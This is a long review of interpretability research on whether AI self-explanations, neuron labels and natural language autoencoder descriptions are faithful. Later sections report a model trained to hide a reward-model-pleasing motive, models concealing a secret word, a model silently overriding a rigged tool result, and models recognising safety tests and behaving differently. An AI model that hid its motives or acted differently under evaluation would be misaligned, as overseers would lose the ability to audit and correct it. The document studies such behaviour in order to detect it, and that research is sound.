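If an explanation helps people predict a model's decisions, that is good evidence that it contains some truth about the model, but a false explanation can also improve predictions. Suppose that people in the areas refused by the bank's postcode model tend to earn less. An observer reads a letter saying that an applicant's income was too low, then sees a similar applicant with a higher income and predicts approval. The letter is false, but her prediction will often be right because the second applicant probably lives outside the refused areas.

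Changing only the income would show that the letter's explanation is unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues allow two features to change because single changes can miss the way features combine, and they use real cases because artificial ones may make no sense. Both are good reasons, but features in real cases are correlated, so it seems best to use both kinds of test.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether any sensible explanation would help. They replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer.

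| Models explained | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |

A model's own explanation always did better than another model's, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That counts against Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that a language model has no access to the process behind its own answers. But the advantage is small, since explanations from a model that knew only the question and the answer provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. The other model's explanations could still be true, because two models that agree on a patient may well have used similar criteria, but most of the headline score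 does not depend on a model reporting anything about itself.

An explanation can be informative without accurately describing how a model reached its answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave one model's reasoning to other models after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On a set of medical calculations, the share of cases where the models agreed rose from 25% to as much as 66%, though they sometimes agreed on the same wrong answer. In a small survey, people also tended to prefer the reasoning that produced more agreement. The reasoning led other models to the first model's answer, but this doesn't establish that the first model reached its answer that way.

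Prediction also cannot distinguish between processes with the same outputs, such as selection sort and insertion sort. The test can measure whether an explanation conveys which features the answer depends on, and roughly how. That may be nearly all a refused applicant needs, but it is not enough for a researcher who wants to know the steps. The test also does not protect every applicant, because NSG is an average, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge.

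### Training for faithful explanations

If rewarding approval can make explanations less faithful, rewarding faithfulness might make them more faithful. Cheah and colleagues tested this by training two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. One question was why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. If the model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the question reads "Jordan secretly stayed late", then "secretly" changed the answer and the explanation should mention it.

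| | Explanation mentions the inserted words | Explanation does not mention them |
|---|---|---|
| The words changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| The words did not change the answer | 0 | 1 |

The inserted words changed the answer in exactly half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned them would receive only half the reward.

The measure of success was the correlation between influence and mention, which is 1 if explanations mention the inserted words exactly when those words mattered and 0 if there is no relation. For randomly chosen words, it rose from close to zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. At those correlations, a model that mentions the words half the time is right in about 77% and 70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", Cheah and colleagues report 0.664 and 0.607. They give the same two figures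 for a separate experiment, in which the models only answered yes or no when asked whether the hint had changed their answer, so one pair may be a mistake.

In that yes-or-no experiment, models trained to detect an influence still failed to mention it in their explanations, often writing that the word had not affected the decision. A model can therefore have usable information about what influenced it and leave it out of its explanation, so better information about its influences would not be enough to make its explanations faithful.

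The improvement carried over to new datasets but hardly to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama reached a correlation of only 0.178 on the teacher hints, and Qwen showed no transfer. This is a serious limitation, because a developer can train on planted hints but wants to learn about influences that nobody planted. The method also scored each explanation by whether the inserted words had changed the original model's answer, so some of the apparent gain may come from changes in how the model answers after training. Explanations became shorter, especially when the model reported no influence, and nobody measured whether people still found them convincing.

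*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a similar attempt for chains of thought. The method samples several chains for each question, scores them with an automatic measure of faithfulness, and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring chain to the lowest. Ferreira and colleagues used almost the same procedure to show drift, but with the reward model's ratings instead of faithfulness scores. The method can only be as good as its measure, because a model can learn to score well on a test of faithfulness without becoming more faithful, just as it can learn to please raters. Researchers should therefore evaluate the result with a test not used in training.

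### Judging explanations by their use

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that self-explanations are highly plausible and questionably faithful, but may still help people make better decisions, and that researchers should directly measure whether they do. For example, a model could lay out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. It could also translate another method's technical explanation into plain language, provided that someone checks the translation.

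In the first of these uses, the explanation works as an argument. A doctor can check a claim about a patient against the scan or the blood test, and how the model came to write the claim doesn't matter. The student who wanted to understand factorials is in much the same position, but the refused loan applicant needs a true statement about the bank's model.

Herrewijnen and colleagues seem to accept this, since they write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and say that usefulness complements faithfulness but cannot replace it. This is in tension with their advice to treat self-explanations as arguments rather than accounts of the model's reasoning. The two positions are compatible if the first applies to claims about the model and the second to claims about the world, but they do not make this distinction. They also offer no experiment. Whether people can judge a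 model's arguments well enough to benefit from them is an open question. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved more wrong answers even though they had the passage in front of them.

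## English labels for neurons and learned features

Researchers who don't want to rely on a model's account of itself can look inside it. They record which texts activate a neuron or a learned feature, then give it a short English label such as "days of the week". A network may have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so language models now write most of the labels. A label written to fit a handful of examples will nearly always sound reasonable, but it is faithful only if it also holds for texts the labeler never saw.

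### How automatic labelling works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and keep the passages that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 those passages, with the neuron's activation next to each word or piece of a word, and ask what the neuron responds to.
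3. Give GPT-4 the resulting label and some passages without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation at each word.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

With $a_i$ for the real activation at word $i$, $s_i$ for the predicted one, and bars for averages, the score is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}.$$

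The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations and around 0 when the two are unrelated. Suppose the label is "the year 2000" and the passage is "founded in 2000 exactly". The neuron's activations on the four words are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The label doesn't cover the neuron's response to "exactly", but the score is still 0.97 because large activations count for much more than small ones.

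Even so, only about 1,700 of the 2023 labels, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. They could raise the scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

Later methods are cheaper and make more use of such feedback. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model and about $200,000 with earlier methods. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses the neuron's activations to revise each label and gets higher correlations than methods that write a label once.

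He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained the model that writes the labels. For each learned feature, it proposes several labels, a second model writes short texts to match each one, and the researchers run those texts through the network. Training then favours a label whose texts activated the feature strongly over one whose texts did not. The researchers compared the results with the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features. Across six layers in three models, texts written from Neuronpedia's labels activated the right feature between 16% and 38% of the time, and texts written from the trained model's labels did so between 27% and 58% of the time. Even the trained model's labels often failed this test, although the features came from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use because the features they extract seem easier to understand than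 neurons.

### What a high score can miss

A label can be too broad, covering texts that don't activate the neuron, or too narrow, leaving out texts that do. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested for both errors in 300 of the 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. To test whether a label was too broad, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases it covered, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron responded. To test whether it was too narrow, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

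On average, 64% of the words that a label covered activated the neuron, and the label covered 50% of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about a class on Wednesday, but not to "Thursday" in another sentence. It also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, labelled as responding to four-digit years, responded to 1959 but not to 2003.

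The original score missed these errors because it used only ten passages, five of which activated the neuron strongly and five of which came from the training text at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers. To expose this, one of the five random passages would have to contain "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is

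$$1-(1-0.001)^5\approx 0.5\%,$$

so the label will almost always get a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test. That figure is less damning than it sounds, since every label in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation for a correlation to pick up.

Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as a response. A label that describes a neuron's strong activations correctly but its weak ones badly is therefore penalized as much as a label that gets the strong ones wrong. This is fair if the label is meant to describe everything the neuron does, but harsh if the weak activations don't affect the model's output.

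Ambiguous wording makes errors in the labels hard to count. More than 30% of the 2023 labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might include pasta or only mozzarella. Another label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron ignores question marks, this label could be right or wrong, depending on how the reader interprets "specifically". Huang and colleagues suggested that researchers might do better to write explanations in a programming language, which is harder to read but unambiguous.

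### Labels that name the wrong thing

Some labels describe something that merely accompanies what the neuron responds to. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) gives examples from networks that process images. A neuron that responds to cartons may get the label "cat" because many of the photographs that activate it most show cats sitting in cartons, and a neuron that responds to spiders' webs may get the label "spider". The activating photographs alone cannot reveal the mistake, so Bouanani and colleagues pair each one with the most similar photograph that activates the neuron less than average, such as a cat on a sofa. They then ask the labelling model what appears in the first set but not in the second.

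The choice of texts can mislead in a subtler way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, the language model from the hate speech experiments. People often found a clear theme in the sentences that activated a neuron most, but the theme was different when the sentences came from another collection of text. A researcher who used only one collection would have had no reason to doubt their label for the neuron.

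Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the texts and partly to how BERT represents them. Any one collection, such as encyclopedia articles or questions from a website, contains only a narrow range of the sentences people could write. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so a neuron's top sentences tend to resemble one another whatever the neuron responds to in general. The illusion appeared for both single neurons and weighted mixtures of them. Learned features are such mixtures, so labelling features instead of neurons does not obviously remove the problem. A labeller can guard against it by using several very different collections of text.

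A feature's public label can differ greatly from what activates it, as a case from He and colleagues shows. Neuronpedia labeled one feature of Google's Gemma-2-9B "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written to match this label, about a button in a web page, produced an activation of zero. The feature responds to the programming language Dart, and a text about Dart's core library produced an activation of 135.5, above the previous recorded high of 80.6.

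In the other case, GPT-5 had labelled a feature of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". The test sentence was about an analyst who "checks", "signs" and "sends" a report, and the feature's activation was also zero. The feature actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fits that word, so it is far too broad rather than a hallucination, as He and colleagues call it. A reader who saw only the activating texts would find it hard to fault.

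Writing new text from a label is a good way to catch labels that are too broad, but it doesn't catch ones that are too narrow. In training, He and colleagues scored each label by the highest activation among the texts written for it, so a label that named one strong trigger and omitted five others would still score well.

### What activates a unit and what it does

Labels usually describe what activates a neuron, but people often take them as descriptions of what the neuron contributes to the answer. These are separate claims, as the arithmetic of a neuron shows. In the neurons that this research mostly concerns, a neuron with activation $a(x)$ on text $x$ adds

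$$a(x)\,w$$

to the running total of numbers that the network passes from layer to layer. The activation changes with the text, but the vector $w$ is fixed. A label based on activating texts describes when $a(x)$ is large. What the neuron does to the output depends on $w$ and on how later layers use it, and a list of activating texts contains neither.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" when a text calls for the name of either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs, which involve computer security and scripture, seem unrelated, but its output is simple. An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

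Different tests bear on the two claims:

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Predict activations from the label | Whether the label fits what activates the unit, on the passages used |
| Write new texts from the label and run them | Whether the label is too broad or names the wrong trigger |
| Collect texts that activate the unit and compare them with the label | Whether the label is too narrow |
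| Switch off, swap or amplify the unit's activation | Whether the unit affects the output in the way the label suggests |

Huang and colleagues ran a test of the last kind. A model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They repeated the prompt, but replaced a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The share of such swaps that produce the expected answer is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

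They did this for labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, which together covered 27% of the neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. In each layer they swapped the neurons with the highest-scoring labels for the relevant concept, and compared the effect with that of swapping random neurons. On most tasks the labels did no better than chance, though labels about numbers did somewhat better.

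Huang and colleagues also ranked neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words in the test sentences, and swapping those neurons had a much larger effect than swapping the ones chosen by GPT-4's labels. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Some neurons did carry the concept, then, and GPT-4's labels had failed to find them. The result is weaker evidence about any single label, because the researchers never found a task on which changing one neuron changed the answer. A correctly labelled neuron could fail the test because it was one of hundreds that contributed.

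Better label writers have mostly made labels more accurate about which inputs activate a feature. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, He et al. scored labels separately on how well they captured the activating inputs and how well they reflected the feature's effect on the output.

| Writer of the label | Written texts activate the feature | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 21.0% | 62.7 | 62.7 |
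| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 77.0 | 63.3 |
| He and colleagues' trained model | 46.1% | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 raised the input score by 14 points and the output score by less than one. The input score improved more in all six layers. This would be expected if the model writing the labels is given mainly texts that activate the feature, because those texts don't show what happens afterwards, however capable the model is. The gap was widest near the end of the network. At 90% of Gemma's depth, the trained model's labels still had an input score above 80, but their output score was the lowest of the five depths tested.

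A feature's clean response to certain inputs is weak evidence that it matters to the model's output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) examines learned features in GPT-2 small that respond strongly to one particular name, using a task in which the model has to choose between two names. With 15 of these features removed at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. The more selectively a feature responded to its name, the less removing it tended to affect the output (a correlation of −0.56). This is a single study of one task in a very small model, so the correlation may not hold elsewhere. But a label such as "the name Mary" could be accurate for all of these features and still explain little about how the model chose its answer.

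### Good labels for an untrained network

In a more extreme example, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of transformers that had random weights and so had learned nothing (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025). They labelled the resulting features automatically, and the labels scored about as well as labels for features of trained models.

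A likely reason is that even a random network turns different words into different patterns of numbers. A sparse autoencoder can find the pattern for "dog", and the label "the word 'dog'" will predict that feature's activations very well. The label is not false, since the feature really does respond to "dog". What fails is the inference that people draw from a page of well-scoring labels, that the researchers have discovered concepts the model learned and uses. A high score can't support that inference if a network with no training gets one too. (Untrained networks can pass some causal tests as well, for a different reason.)

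Researchers can use networks with random weights as a control. If labels for the trained model score no higher than labels for a random network, the score measures something other than learning. Features for specific words would be easy to find in both networks, so a fairer comparison would focus on labels that depend on context, such as sarcasm.

### The case that neurons have one main job

Researchers turned to learned features because labelling neurons seemed hopeless. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to apparently unrelated things, and no short label can be accurate for a neuron with several unrelated triggers. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. In October 2026, Cammarata, a founder of the 2023 labelling project, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*,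 arguing that researchers had misread the classic examples and that most neurons can be understood directly.

The most famous example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. Other neurons seem to spread from one meaning to a related one during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

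A neuron's positive and negative activations, called its poles, need separate labels because a negative activation adds the opposite of $w$. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but the two figures come from different models and criteria, so the increase doesn't measure progress in labelling.

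Cammarata warns against treating the 90% figure as precise, since it depends on what counts as one function and how far down the list of activations a researcher looks. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The labelling tool used only the words before each activation, so it missed what the neuron was predicting.

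Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, studied neurons' outputs and reported a compatible result in November 2026. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This differs from Cammarata's claim. The John neuron contributes one concept on two unrelated occasions, so it would not count toward that 1%, but a label based on its inputs would have to list both occasions or miss the connection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they chose neurons by both triggers and outputs. Those neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained for the purpose. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

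The critics include Christopher Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of the 2023 tests by Huang and colleagues, who called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The two estimates don't strictly conflict, just as a person could know what 90% of the words in a legal code mean and still be unable to predict how a court would decide a case.

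### Would cleaner units make labels faithful?

A neuron can get a bad label because no short label would be accurate. Cleaner units, which do only one thing, avoid this problem, but a labeller can still mislabel them by naming the cat instead of the carton, for example. The Dart feature is about as clean as a unit can be, and its public label was still wrong.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, provides the best evidence that clean units can also have good labels. AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways. In one test, a second model used only a description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. In another, it could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection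 of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The 95% is less impressive than it looks because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the label "American states" will separate its passages from random ones almost as well as "Colorado", since few random passages mention any state. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes, which a small random sample would probably miss.

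Their third test is more demanding. They switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that a model had predicted from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The test improves on a plain correlation because it weights each error by its effect on the model, so a description loses little by ignoring weak activations if they have little effect. But it tests only the first claim, because the substituted activation is still multiplied by the neuron's own $w$, and the result would be the same if the description omitted or misstated what the neuron does to the output.

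Whether weak activations have little effect is disputed. Tigges and colleagues found that deleting the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, but they left one part of the network untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, calculates that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons once that part is included. It also applies the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai plan to label neurons themselves to test the 90% claim but have not yet published results.

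Even if 95% of labels were right, about 14,000 of the 286,000 neurons behind one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would be mislabelled. Explaining a particular answer doesn't require reading every label, since other researchers have found that fairly small groups of neurons can account for specific behaviours. But the choice of which neurons matter then becomes part of the explanation, and even accurate labels can't show that the choice was right.

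## English descriptions of a model's internal states

A label describes one neuron or learned feature, but thousands may be active while a network processes a single word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that describes a whole activation in a few short paragraphs of English. The model that writes these descriptions receives a real internal state, unlike a model explaining its own answer. It is rewarded in training for text from which another model can rebuild that state. It is now disputed whether such text must also be true of the state.

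### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

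$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one, $\bar h$ the average activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over many texts. If always guessing the average activation gives a squared error of 0.50, and rebuilding it from the text gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

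The FVE can rise even when the text is unreadable, and some early runs that started from plain copies of the model ended in garbled text this way. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on written summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where the passage stops, and the verbalizer learns to produce that summary from the activation. This step alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then adds a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from what it learned from the summaries, much like the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point in approval training.

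The summaries and the penalty keep the descriptions plausible, and any pressure towards faithfulness has to come from reconstruction. Opus 4.5 writes the summaries by guessing from the passage, without seeing the activations, so the verbalizer learns what a sensible description sounds like before reconstruction affects its training.

### What the descriptions have helped to find

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. "Rabbit" disappeared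 from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before any obvious hint of it in the question. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

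Anthropic also tested NLAs in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed reward models liked, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports that agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs without seeing the training data that implanted the motive. Agents without an NLA succeeded in under 3%, even with other tools for inspecting the network.

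That is an improvement, but at least 85% of the runs with an NLA still failed. The activations also came from a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the odd habits but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is also fairly encouraging. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and tested whether the description named the word that completes the analogy. Although the verbalizers had been trained only on single activations, across four open models they named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time when the researchers took the activations at the words themselves, and almost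 never named the subtracted word. The researchers also subtracted an original model's activations from those of versions that others had trained to conceal a secret word. The descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the altered models.

### Invented details

The descriptions also contain a lot of invention. While describing the carrot couplet, the NLA claimed that the text included the words "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split descriptions into separate claims and compare them with the text. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, give the resulting rates for the Opus 4.6 NLA:

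| Kind of claim | Supported by the text |
|---|---|
| Theme, such as Korean dynastic history | 64% |
| Named person, place or thing | 28% |
| Specific detail, such as a quotation | 24% |

False claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a source that was relevant to the subject but absent from the passage. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods.

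The NLAs that Anthropic released for smaller open models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. The descriptions were still informative, since a judge who saw only the description could pick the passage's true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time. In one example, the passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but the last two sound partly like "Grizzell".

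These rates do not directly measure faithfulness, because a claim can be false of the text and still true of the activation. A model given a text about a dynasty may well represent one of its kings the text never names. For this reason, Zhang and Turner avoid calling such claims false. (They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, which is not how Jacovi and Goldberg use the word.) But a verbalizer that makes up quotations may also make up claims about the model's thoughts, and there is no transcript of those thoughts to check the claims against.

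### Identifying a state without describing it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argued in October 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that better reconstruction would not solve this problem. A description can contain enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. In their example, one clause of a description lists words that trigger the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other explains the state as a decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case deleting the explanation would not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing the explanation with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

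A codebook shows how far this can go. Suppose a verbalizer and a reconstructor have both learned the following entries.

| What the activation represents | Sentence the verbalizer writes |
|---|---|
| A plan to rhyme with "rabbit" | "The text is a recipe for onion soup." |
| A belief that the user is Russian | "The text is a weather forecast." |
| The number 491 | "The text is a landlord's letter." |

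The reconstructor looks up each sentence in the codebook and rebuilds the right activation every time. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is therefore 1, even though every sentence is false. The sentences are also good English, so a reader has no reason to suspect a codebook.

Zhang and Turner came close to building such a codebook. They trained an NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way, except that they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. The resulting NLA had an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one trained on ordinary summaries, although 99.3% of its claims were untrue of the text. But 92.4% of the ordinary NLA's claims were untrue too, which weakens the comparison. Claude's false summaries also usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained only on summaries of the ending reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may therefore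 account for much of the FVE of the NLA trained on false summaries.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found clearer codes in small artificial experiments, where templates generated the texts and every fact was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false wording. When Dingeto gave the same descriptions to a reconstructor trained separately, the false wording lost most of its effect, while true statements kept theirs.

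Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But a code could also rely on false statements, whose meaning is preserved in translation. A reconstructor that has learned to connect onion soup with the rabbit rhyme might do so just as well from a French description.

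### The Texas experiment

For comparison, Šekrst and Geld use an experiment from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced which learned features contributed to the answer and found a group that seemed to represent Texas.

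They then identified features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had played no part, the answer should have remained "Austin".

"The state containing Dallas" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first shows how Texas enters into the model's answer. The two phrases would get the same score if the reconstructor produced the same activation from both. The intervention instead tests whether the model reaches Austin through Texas. Its result also comes from the model under study, whereas an NLA's score comes from a reconstructor that was trained together with the verbalizer.

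This kind of check has weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues found the features with a more readable replacement model, which imitates the original imperfectly, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found evidence that the model used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas, so the result supports one part of the explanation but does not show that the explanation is complete. Tracing each prompt takes considerable human work, so a method that writes its explanations automatically is attractive.

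### Do the corroborating experiments answer the objection?

Besides using the reconstruction score, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked each of their case studies by another method, and several of those checks resemble the Texas experiment. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" produced rhymes about mice, so the reconstructor must be using those words in something like their ordinary sense. If it were using a codebook, a change such as "onion soup" to "tomato soup" would have no predictable effect on a rhyme.

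Adding "mouse" to an activation may merely make the model more likely to write "mouse". Another of their experiments is less open to this objection. With a system prompt stating that even numbers earned a reward, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were "penalized" and added the resulting difference to the activation. Odd answers became more common, although the edit contained no request for them. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

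Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits affect the model, but reply that the evidence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They add that the intervention does not establish whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. They are right about the source of the evidence. But there are similar doubts about what the features in the Texas result represent, and researchers can learn something from changing a state without settling whether it counts as a "belief". The Russian case is also impressive, because the description led to a specific prediction about the training data that could easily have been wrong.

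Sometimes a check confirms only part of a description. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and tracing its features confirmed this. They also mentioned deception at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive, because the earlier descriptions did not mention deception. This interpretation is reasonable, but the feature tracing did not test it.

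The objection is strongest where auditors most want help, such as in checking whether a model has recognised a safety test. Such tests are less informative if the model behaves well because it recognises them, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised it was being tested. They sampled descriptions at 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never expressed a suspicion of being tested. Anthropic gives a figure of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

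Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect that belief. Making prompts more realistic lowered their measure of it or left the measure unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried. The measure rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted that direction.

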